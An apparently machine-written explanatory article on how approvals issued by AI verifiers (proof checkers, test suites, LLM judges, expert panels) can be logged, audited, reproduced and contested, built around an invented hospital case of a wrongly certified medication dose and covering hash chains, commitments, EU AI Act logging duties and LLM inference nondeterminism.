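# Auditing and explaining AI verification: can a certification decision be traced and accounted for?

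## Verifiers, verdicts and certificates

AI verification means checking an AI system's outputs against a stated requirement before people rely on them. The output may be a mathematical proof, a piece of software or a medical note, and the checker may be a program, a second AI model or a group of experts. When an output passes, somebody usually issues a statement that it meets the requirement, and others rely on that statement without repeating the check. Auditing and explaining AI verification concerns whether an outsider can later trace how a particular approval was reached, test whether it was right and identify who is accountable for it.

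### Basic terms

A *verifier* is a program, model, person or organisation that decides whether an AI output meets a stated requirement. The *specification* is the written form of that requirement. A *verdict* is the verifier's result for one output, such as pass, fail or a score. A *certificate* is a lasting statement, based on a verdict, that the output meets the requirement. The *certification decision* is the act of issuing or refusing the certificate, including any threshold, rule for combining verdicts or human approval involved.

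Industry has long separated these steps for ordinary products. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a "decision" as a conclusion about whether an object has been shown to meet its requirements, and "attestation" as issuing a statement based on that decision. It reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object, as does *Certification*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. Under this definition, a hospital that checks its own AI-written notes issues a "declaration". People use "certification" more loosely for AI outputs, so a reader cannot tell from the word "certified" alone whether the issuer had a stake in the result. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity also does not provide a legal guarantee by itself.

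Because certifying is a separate act from verifying, a correct verdict can lead to a bad decision, for instance when the specification is wrong. In autumn 2026 OpenAI submitted an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A computer confirmed that the formal proof was valid. The five experts who reviewed it, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the harder question was whether the theorem proved was the theorem announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. If they had certified the announcement on the computer's verdict alone, they would have vouched for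 more than the verdict covered, and the certificate would have been true only by luck.

A badly chosen threshold does similar damage. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each statement in a clinical text against the patient's chart. In the paper's printed example, the chart supports 27 of 30 statements in an AI-written account of a hospital stay. Two more lack support, one of them a wrong reason for putting the patient on a breathing tube, and the chart never mentions the last. A hospital that certifies texts when at least 90% of their statements are supported would approve this one. Even if all 30 verdicts were right, a certificate that the text contains nothing unsupported would be false.

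### The main kinds of verifier

**Proof checkers.** A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its *kernel* is a small program that decides whether a formal proof is valid. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in the software that searches for proofs cannot make an invalid proof pass. Others can run a stored Lean proof through the kernel again, and a command lists the axioms on which the proof rests, which exposes any gap its writer left open. A Lean proof is therefore a *checkable certificate*, meaning that it carries evidence others can check without trusting whoever produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which uses Lean to grade AI attempts at open problems, still depends on trust in the kernel, the comparison tool around it and the sandbox in which that tool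 runs. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, stresses that what a theorem means is a separate question from whether its proof is valid. In November 2025, for example, an AI system proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) opened an online discussion that day, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, pointed out that Erdős had posed two versions and that the proof settled the easier one.

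**Test suites.** A test suite runs software on prepared cases and compares the results with the expected ones. It records a pass or fail for each test, and anyone with the code, the tests and a matching environment can run them again. It gives no information about anything the tests do not cover. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers made the certification decision in this experiment, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had received a passing verdict from the tests, some for poor style and some because they did not fix the problem. METR's estimate corrects for inconsistency among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that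 the projects had adopted years before. The AI patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, with one attempt each and no feedback, so the figure does not carry over to current agents.

**Statistical detectors.** A detector of machine-written essays or synthetic images computes a score from features of the output and compares it with a threshold. It reports the score, or sometimes only the label, without reasons. An essay that scores 0.83 fails at a threshold of 0.8 and passes at 0.9, so the score means little to a later reader who doesn't know the threshold. Often there is also little specification to consult, because the detector's standard comes from its training examples.

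**LLM judges.** An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to assess an output, usually against a written rubric. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) includes a rubric for medical answers. The judge is given a claim and the clinical guideline passage it cites, and must decide whether the passage supports the claim, without using outside knowledge. A contradiction on any point outweighs support elsewhere, and when two labels fit equally well, the claim gets the less favourable one. LLM judges produce a label and usually a *rationale*, the verifier's stated reasons for its verdict. They are already common in research on medical records. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 28 studies on clinical language processing, 21 of which used an LLM judge on clinical documentation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists discharge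 summaries among the texts these judges evaluate.

**Human panels and certifying bodies.** Experts can weigh things that the writers of a rubric did not foresee. In the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty referees read 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees per proof, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Such judgements are subjective, however, and the work must be repeated for each new AI system. A panel leaves reports and, if it is careful, its rules of procedure, but a certifying body has to leave a fuller record. European Accreditation quotes ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, as requiring at least one assigned person to make the decision based on all the information from the evaluation and its review. The process described in iTeh's summary of the standard, *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012*,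 also includes certification documents, a directory of certified items, records, and a procedure for complaints and appeals.

### An invented case

In this invented case, an 82-year-old woman enters hospital taking the blood thinner apixaban, 5 mg twice a day. On the fourth day her kidneys are working less well, and a doctor halves the dose to 2.5 mg. When she goes home, an AI system uses her chart to draft the discharge summary for her family doctor, and the draft lists the dose as 5 mg.

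The hospital runs an LLM judge, bought from a vendor, on every draft summary. Its quality office wrote the judge's rubric: break the summary into single statements; compare each with the chart and nothing else; where chart entries conflict, follow the latest order; return "pass" only if the chart supports every statement. The judge returns "pass" with this rationale: "The chart supports every statement in the summary. Medications and doses match the inpatient orders." Hospital software then attaches a certificate, "This summary contains nothing that the patient's chart does not support", and a ward doctor releases the document. The family doctor renews the prescription at 5 mg. Three months later the woman is back in hospital with internal bleeding, and her daughter asks how the dose passed the check.

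Most of this example is realistic. *CuraView* (2026), another system for checking discharge summaries, has a category for medication errors, such as aspirin 81 mg being changed to 325 mg. VeriFact works much like the invented judge. It splits the text into statements, retrieves the chart entries most relevant to each, and has a language model label the statement and give a reason. On AI-written summaries, its best configuration matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. But Chung and colleagues note that VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true and can retrieve an outdated entry after a clinician has corrected the information in a newer note, a weakness that closely fits the apixaban case.

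### Six questions about one verdict

The daughter's question has several parts, and each needs different evidence.

1. **What did anyone record?** An *audit trail* is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record of the events and approvals behind a decision. *Traceability* is the possibility of linking the decision to the inputs, versions, settings and people that produced it.
2. **Can someone reproduce the verdict?** *Reproducibility* is the possibility of running the verifier again on the same input and getting the same verdict.
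3. **Can someone check whether it was correct?** This means comparing the summary with the chart under the rubric, whatever the judge did.
4. **What caused it?** The rationale answers this only if it is a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually caused the verdict and is not just plausible.
5. **Can the patient contest it?** *Contestability* is the possibility for an affected person to challenge a verdict before someone able to change it.
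6. **Who answers for it?** *Accountability* is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. Suppose the hospital kept the draft, the chart as it stood that day, the rubric, the judge's version and settings, and the doctor's approval. If the vendor has since withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can run it again. If the model is still available, it may return "pass" a hundred times out of a hundred, which shows that the error is stable, but the dose is still wrong. A pharmacist with the chart open can find the mistake in minutes without knowing its cause. The judge may never have received the order from day four, or the order may have been in its input and had no effect. An engineer may settle that point exactly while the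 patient, whom nobody told about the judge, has no office to turn to. If such an office exists, it may correct the dose and withdraw the certificate without requiring the hospital, the vendor or the ward doctor to justify what they did. A hospital can also accept blame and pay compensation for a verdict it is unable to reconstruct.

Correctness is also usually harder to check than it is for a single dose. Three clinicians labelled each statement in the VeriFact data. Among sentences from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician marked as not supported, agreement was only 31.4%. This selection lowers the figure because it excludes every sentence that all three found supported, but a certificate matters most for the sentences that remain.

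Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Auditable Agents* about AI agents, systems that act by calling tools and sending messages. An auditor of an agent's action must establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The auditor can fail to establish any one of these while establishing the rest. For instance, a log may show that an agent queried a database but not include the query or the data returned. The paper's list omits reproduction and contestation. The paper also uses "accountability" to mean an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, which is narrower than obliging someone to answer for an action.

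### Audits and auditability

An *audit* of a certification decision is a later examination of it by someone who did not make it. Most writing on AI audits is instead about auditing the AI system itself. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give the example of ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in the US justice system on their risk of reoffending, which found racial bias against defendants of colour. An audit of that kind at the hospital would measure how often the drafting system writes a wrong dose, while an audit of the verifier would measure how often the judge passes a wrong dose. The two rates can differ widely. If the drafting system rarely erred, the hospital would see few complaints even with a judge that passed everything, until the drafts got worse.

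OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits a verifier, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public programming tasks and tests that determine whether an AI system has solved them. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, about a third of the full set. A parallel review by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200. Some tests failed working code because they required details missing from the task description. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

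Auditors need to define an audit's boundaries as carefully as its object. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, criticises one that claimed to cover systems for diagnosing melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity. The hospital's verifier likewise includes both a language model and software that selects chart entries. If that software dropped the order from day four, a test of the model on complete charts would not detect the error.

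*Auditability* is a property a system can have whether or not anyone audits it. Verma and colleagues define it as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against set standards. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. A model whose inner workings nobody understands can still be auditable if its documentation, data and logs are open to an outsider. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence, and they describe auditing as reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. The hospital's judge could be auditable for years without anyone auditing it. An auditor could also arrive after the bleeding and be unable to reach a finding because the hospital had overwritten its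 logs.

The hospital may not control this property. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* discusses an ethics audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied training data and models, and the auditors assessed how far this dependence limited what they and the company could examine. A hospital that buys its judge from a vendor is in the same position, and the contract it signed partly determines what an auditor can see three months later.

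## What must be recorded to reconstruct a verdict

### The outsider test in financial auditing

Accountants who certify a company's financial statements face the same problem as the hospital, because somebody may question the certificate long after the work is done. For auditors of US listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules on records in *AS 1215*. An experienced auditor with no earlier link to the engagement must be able to understand from the file what procedures the firm performed, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and on what dates. The PCAOB's original proposal adapted the experienced-auditor test from the rules for US government audits. An amended version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

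Other provisions address ways a file can be misleading. Auditors must keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusion, and must document disagreements within the team. An oral explanation alone cannot replace missing papers, though it may clarify other written evidence. The firm has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file, which it then keeps for seven years. During that time nobody may delete anything from it, and every addition must carry a date, a name and a reason.

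For an LLM judge, the experienced outsider would be someone who knows how such judges work and can read a patient's chart. The daughter need not be able to follow the record herself. The rule on oral explanations matters even more here than in accounting, because asking a language model to explain a verdict from three months ago only produces new text. The standard also lets the amount of documentation depend on the risk of error and on how much judgement the work involved. An LLM judge therefore needs extensive documentation, while a Lean proof needs little because anyone can rerun the check from the proof itself.

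### What to keep for an LLM judge

The record must first describe the procedure, which includes identifying the model. A vendor can replace the model without changing the product name, so the record needs a version number and preferably a hash of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice two files with the same hash are identical. A hospital that runs the model itself can compute the hash. If the vendor runs it, the hospital can only record the hash the vendor states, unless a cryptographic proof shows that a named model produced the output.

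The same model can give different verdicts under different instructions, so the record must include the system prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions, and the version of the rubric in force on the day of the verdict. Hospitals tend to revise rubrics after complaints, and an auditor who checks an old verdict against a new rubric may report a breach that never happened or overlook a real one.

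Language models usually choose each next word partly at random. The record should include the sampling settings that control this: the temperature, which sets how much randomness the model uses, and the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. It should also include any limit on the length of the answer, because a judge that runs out of space may never reach the last statements in a summary. Every call to the judge should be recorded too. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that someone running a randomised program can repeat it until it gives the result they want. If the hospital's software retried failed summaries and saved only the last answer, the file would show a pass with no trace of the earlier failures. The accountants' rule about keeping contradictory evidence would require keeping the failed attempts as well.

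The evidence consists of the exact text of the draft summary and the reference material the judge compared it with. The record must preserve the chart entries that the selection software picked out, as they read when the judge received them. A link to the patient's chart is not enough, because charts change daily and the judge received only some of the entries.

To reconstruct the conclusion, an auditor needs the judge's raw output, the rules other software used to turn it into a verdict, and the threshold for issuing a certificate. A parser that only searches for the word "pass" will also find it in "this summary does not pass". In the VeriFact example, a summary with three faulty statements would have passed a 90% threshold.

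Finally, the record should show who released the summary, whether they changed it or overrode the judge, and who had approved this judge for this use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It asks them instead to name a reviewer and specify that person's authority to decide, when they should step in and how to escalate.

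### The record for the apixaban case

Suppose that the hospital had kept all of this. The record for the woman's summary might look as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output checked | Draft 1, full text, including "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" |
| Chart evidence given to the judge | Full text of 14 chart entries with their times. Only one concerns apixaban: the admission order for 5 mg |
| Selection software | Version 2.1, set to pick the 14 most relevant entries; search index last rebuilt on day three |
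| Model | Vendor's judge, version 3.2, with the weight hash from the vendor's signed release notice |
| Instructions | System prompt version 7; rubric version 4, which includes the rule to follow the latest order |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2; seed 4411; limit of 4,000 tokens (word fragments); one call, no retries |
| Raw output | Labels for 31 statements and the rationale. The dose is "supported", citing the admission order |
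| Parsing and threshold | Parser version 1.3 found 31 labels; a pass requires 31 of 31 "supported" |
| Release | Day seven: certificate at 10:42; ward doctor opened the summary at 10:44 and released it at 10:45, with no edits and no override |
| Approvals | Head of quality approved judge 3.2 and rubric 4 for adult wards. Waiver: a test on changed medication orders postponed by 90 days |

An outsider with this file could answer the daughter within a day. The order that halved the dose never reached the judge because the selection software searched an index that was older than the order. The judge applied the rubric correctly to the evidence it received, but the certificate was still false because it made a claim about the whole chart.

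The inquiry would fail without the chart evidence, because the rest of the file would look much the same whether the order never arrived or the judge overlooked it. The rationale, "Medications and doses match the inpatient orders", fits both cases. So does the citation of the admission order, since a judge can cite an old order while missing a newer one. The only remaining clue would be the date of the search index, if it had been logged.

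Running the check again could mislead the hospital. The index now includes the order from day four, so the judge might well fail the summary, and the hospital might conclude that the original pass was a random error by the vendor's model. It would then complain to the vendor and leave its own indexing fault in place. If the seed or the parser version were missing from the record, the doubts would be smaller, and an investigator could partly settle them by testing.

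### Approvals and waivers as log entries

Some entries in this file date from months before the patient arrived. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to record that history. In their design, small pieces of software called emitters log events in a language model's lifecycle, such as training on a particular version of a dataset, an evaluation, a deployment, a change to a prompt template or an incident.

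People add their own entries to the same log. An approval authorises something, such as putting a model version into use. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within limits of time or scope. An attestation states, for instance, that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records its owner, the reason, the models or deployments it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. In many organisations the technical history is in engineering tools and the approvals are in email threads, so nobody can put the two in order afterwards. With both in one log, an auditor can filter for a single deployment and see whether it was approved before or after it went live. *Audit Trails* also suggests stricter profiles for particular sectors, under which a high-risk deployment would need a prior approval in the log.

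In one of the paper's invented scenarios, which resembles the hospital's, NoteAssist drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans. Months after its introduction, a patient safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. The investigators need to know which version was active, which prompts it used, how these changed and how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited. In the apixaban case, the waiver would be the most useful record of this sort. Because it names the head of quality, investigators could go beyond the technical finding about an index and ask that person why they let the judge run before anyone had tested it on changed orders.

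The log is append-only, so users can add entries but cannot change or remove existing ones. For histories that span several organisations, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. The vendor keeps its training and evaluation logs private but publishes a signed reference to the relevant entry, together with a few non-sensitive fields such as the model version and a hash. The hospital stores that reference in its own log. An auditor can later check that the vendor's entry is the one the hospital relied on, although the underlying evidence stays with the vendor and the daughter is dealing with the hospital.

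The paper lists several limits. A trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. A busy system can generate millions of records, which are useless without tools to search and summarise them. Systems with several components need matching log formats, so the hospital's selection software and its judge must both log under a common reference. The fields that all entries share identify a model, a dataset and a deployment but not an individual output, so the hospital would have to add an identifier linking each draft to its chart evidence, verdict, certificate and release.

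The paper's evidence that the design works is a small open-source Python library and a walkthrough of its own scenarios. This shows that engineers can build such a log with little effort, but not whether auditors who have one reach better findings than auditors who don't. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how people use these logs in practice.

### Making later changes detectable

A log is normally a file. Kroll and colleagues note that anyone able to write to it can replace its contents with events unrelated to what the software did, and that intruders often do this to hide what they did. After an injury, the hospital may also have reasons to alter the log. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, though it cannot prevent them.

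The basic tool is the same kind of hash that identifies the model's weights. The function that computes it is written *H*, and the widely used SHA-256 turns data of any length into 256 bits. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to everything before it:

*h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)*

Here *e_i* is the entry at position *i*, *h_i* is the hash stored with it, and *h_0* is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has four entries: the approval of the rubric (*e_1*), the chart evidence sent to the judge (*e_2*), the verdict (*e_3*) and the release (*e_4*). Someone at the hospital later inserts the order from day four into *e_2* so that the blame falls on the vendor's model. When an auditor recomputes the chain from the start, the hash for *e_1* matches the stored *h_1*, but the hash for the altered *e_2* differs from the stored *h_2*. The auditor then knows that the log can't be trusted from *e_2*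 onward.

A forger who controls the whole file can get around this by recomputing *h_2*, *h_3* and *h_4* after making the change, which leaves the chain consistent. The protection depends on somebody else holding a copy of the latest hash. If the hospital sends *h_4* to a regulator or a timestamping service every evening, the last hash of the forged chain won't match the copy on file there. Ojewale and colleagues mention signatures and outside timestamps as ways to strengthen a log, but their Python library uses a plain chain. Deleting the newest entries from such a chain leaves a shorter one that still passes, so replaying it can't confirm that nobody has cut it short unless there is an outside copy of the last hash. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying is enough to confirm this.

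A chain is also awkward for an outsider who wants to verify one entry. To get from the apixaban verdict to the latest hash, the daughter's lawyer would need every later entry, including those of other patients. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The hospital hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remains. The hospital publishes this final hash, called the root.

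Each round halves the number of hashes, so a log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds (2^20 is 1,048,576). To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the hospital hands over the entry and 20 hashes, one for each round. The lawyer hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final value equals the published root, the entry was in the log when the hospital published the root. With SHA-256 the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the lawyer sees no other patient's data.

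Chains and trees protect entries once they are written, and a cryptographic commitment can fix the rules before anyone applies them. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. A simple method is to compute *c = H(r, m)*, where *m* is the document and *r* is a long random number that serves as the key. The hospital publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. Nobody can work out the document from *c*, and the hospital cannot later find a different document that matches *c*. When a court asks, the hospital reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

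The date of publication has to be reliable, so Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing in a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. A hospital that committed to its rubric, system prompt and threshold before the first summary could not produce a more convenient rubric after the bleeding. Kroll and colleagues also propose separate commitments to the decision rule, the inputs and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without disclosing the data behind it, would then show that this rule applied to these inputs gives this outcome. They concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

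A commitment does not guarantee that the hospital will later reveal the document. The hospital might have sealed gibberish, or might claim to have lost the key. Everyone would then know that something was wrong, but not what it was. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the failure and assume the worst about the missing document. US federal courts already have a similar power. If a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information, and does so to deprive the other side of it, the court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party.

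### What a tamper-evident log can miss

Software logs only the events its programmers chose to record. If the hospital's system discards failed attempts before writing to the log, the chain will verify without error even though the failed attempts are missing. An auditor has to look for such gaps by comparing the log's totals with records that the hospital doesn't control. If the vendor billed for 1,100 calls in a week and the log contains 1,000, someone has to explain the other 100.

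A hash protects a false entry as well as a true one. The system may record "reviewed by ward doctor" whenever a doctor clicks a button, even if the doctor hasn't read the page. In the table above, the release came one minute after the doctor opened the summary. That interval is better evidence of the quality of the review than the review entry itself, and an auditor has it only because the software logged both times.

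The hospital could even keep two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to the daughter's lawyer. Each chain would be consistent, and each Merkle proof would match the root its reader had received. The readers could discover the deception only by comparing their latest hashes or by getting the hash from a single public place, which is another reason to publish it in a newspaper instead of emailing it to whoever asks.

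An honest and complete log also does not show that the rules were good. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code. The same point applies to verifiers. If the hospital's rubric had omitted medication doses, a commitment would prove only that the hospital had used an inadequate rubric consistently.

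### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

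The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list omits the model version, the settings and the threshold for a match, so a log could comply and still fail the accountants' outsider test. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for all other high-risk systems.

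*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. In the invented case the daughter asks after three months, when any such logs should still exist. If the bleeding had started after seven months, the logs might already have been lawfully deleted, unless a court or regulator considered six months too short for a system that checks medication. The PCAOB's seven-year retention period is much better suited to harms that develop slowly.

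None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as in employment and education, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. A system of a type already lawfully on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

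### Whether the Act covers verifiers

Many verifiers will fall outside these rules. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A proof assistant's kernel, which applies fixed logical rules, probably does not meet that definition, and a panel of human experts clearly does not. An LLM judge does, but the rules apply to it only if it is also high-risk.

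One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is through Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A detector that flags exam essays as machine-written, or an AI judge that checks AI-written assessments of job applicants, could plausibly qualify. Human involvement would not change that, according to the firm's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because it alters neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. Checking discharge summaries for accuracy does not obviously belong to any of the eight areas.

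The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law, which includes the EU's rules on medical devices. An AI component is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product under those laws and the product requires a third-party assessment. An AI system that is itself such a product can also be high-risk. Under the Digital Omnibus's new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers them. The regulation's preamble adds that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that this purpose does not include efficiency, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety.

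The vendor's description of the judge could therefore decide much of the question. "Prevents medication errors" describes a safety function, while "improves the quality of documentation" sounds like quality control. A regulator could answer that a failure of the judge endangers patients however the vendor describes it, and the apixaban case would support that view. The vendor could reply that the drafting system created the danger and the judge merely failed to catch it. Even if the regulator won, the duty would arise only if the drafting system, or the judge itself, were a medical device requiring outside assessment. A hospital that wants to reconstruct its verdicts should not count on the Act to make its vendor keep the evidence, and needs to put the fields in the contract.

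### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The chart entries sent to the judge are the most essential evidence for the inquiry and the most private part of the record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their purposes require. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, as Regulation 2026/1744 confirms. If the judge is not a high-risk system, the hospital cannot cite the Act's logging duties to justify keeping patient data in the log.

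Ojewale and colleagues advise developers to minimise personal content, prefer metadata to raw text and redact what remains. Following this advice, their library logs hashes of each request to a deployed model and its response, along with the response time and an optional short preview, which can be redacted by default. A hospital that kept only these records could confirm that a surviving copy of the chart evidence was genuine, but it could not recover the evidence from the hash. The design allows entries to point to fuller logs with tighter access, and a medical verifier needs those fuller logs.

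Append-only storage makes deletion harder still. If the chart text sits inside a chained entry and the hospital erases it, nobody can recompute that entry's hash, and a lawful deletion looks like tampering. The usual remedy is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. The hospital can then delete the text without breaking the chain, provided it logs the deletion and the reason.

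A plain hash can still reveal private information. Someone who knows the format of a medication order can hash "apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day" and "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" and see which one matches the recorded hash. A commitment prevents this because the guesser would also need the random opening key. Once the hospital destroys both the text and the key, the value left in the chain no longer reveals the dose.

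Better still, the hospital can avoid making a second copy, because it already has to keep the chart for years as part of the patient's medical record. The log could list the 14 entries by identifier and version, together with a commitment to their text, and an auditor with access to the chart could look them up. This works only if the chart system keeps earlier versions of an entry after someone corrects it, which the hospital should test before relying on the chart.

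These records also affect staff. The times at which the ward doctor opened and released the summary would help an inquiry, but a manager could also use them to rank doctors by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify monitoring workers, and they want access to the log to be limited and recorded.

The hospital must be able to suspend deletion once somebody raises a concern, whatever retention period it chooses. When the daughter asks her question, the hospital and the vendor should both freeze the record of her mother's summary that day. Otherwise a routine clean-up could erase the raw output while they are still discussing who should look for it.

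## Whether a verdict can be reproduced

After the hospital and the vendor have frozen the record, running the judge again on the saved inputs may reproduce the original verdict but not the original rationale. For example, the judge might return "pass" in all five runs, but cite the admission order in three and give only a general assurance in the other two. The hospital could then call its decisions consistent, but an auditor who wants to use the rationale as evidence needs the reasons to be consistent too.

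Even a perfect match does not prove that the original run took place as recorded. Suppose the hospital's software released the summary on day seven without calling the judge, and an employee ran the judge that evening to fill the gap in the file. A re-run three months later could still match the file word for word. Only evidence created during the original run can rule this out.

### Why the same input can give different answers

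At a temperature of 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so chance should play no part in its answer. Hosted models still give varying answers because of how computers add. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and they round after every addition. A machine that keeps three digits turns 1,230 + 23.4 into 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 equals 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) equals 0.1.

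A model adds up long lists of numbers to score the possible next tokens, and the order of addition can depend on other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the graphics processor (GPU) divides the sums differently depending on the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires adding *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone in its batch, two parts of the GPU add one pair each, which gives (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In a batch of four requests, one part adds all four numbers in turn, which gives ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two sums can differ in their last digits.

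Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which engineers had often blamed for varying answers, plays no part when a language model generates text. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical results every time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. But the hospital controls only its own request and can't recreate the traffic from other customers that shared the server at 10:42 on day seven.

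A difference in the last digits usually has no effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

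Repeated runs of a judge can reach different verdicts if their text diverges before the verdict. This has many more chances to happen when the judge reasons for several paragraphs first than when the verdict is the first word of its answer.

### Deterministic serving in late 2026

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

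Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang less than two weeks later. vLLM has a similar mode, which its documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels as beta.

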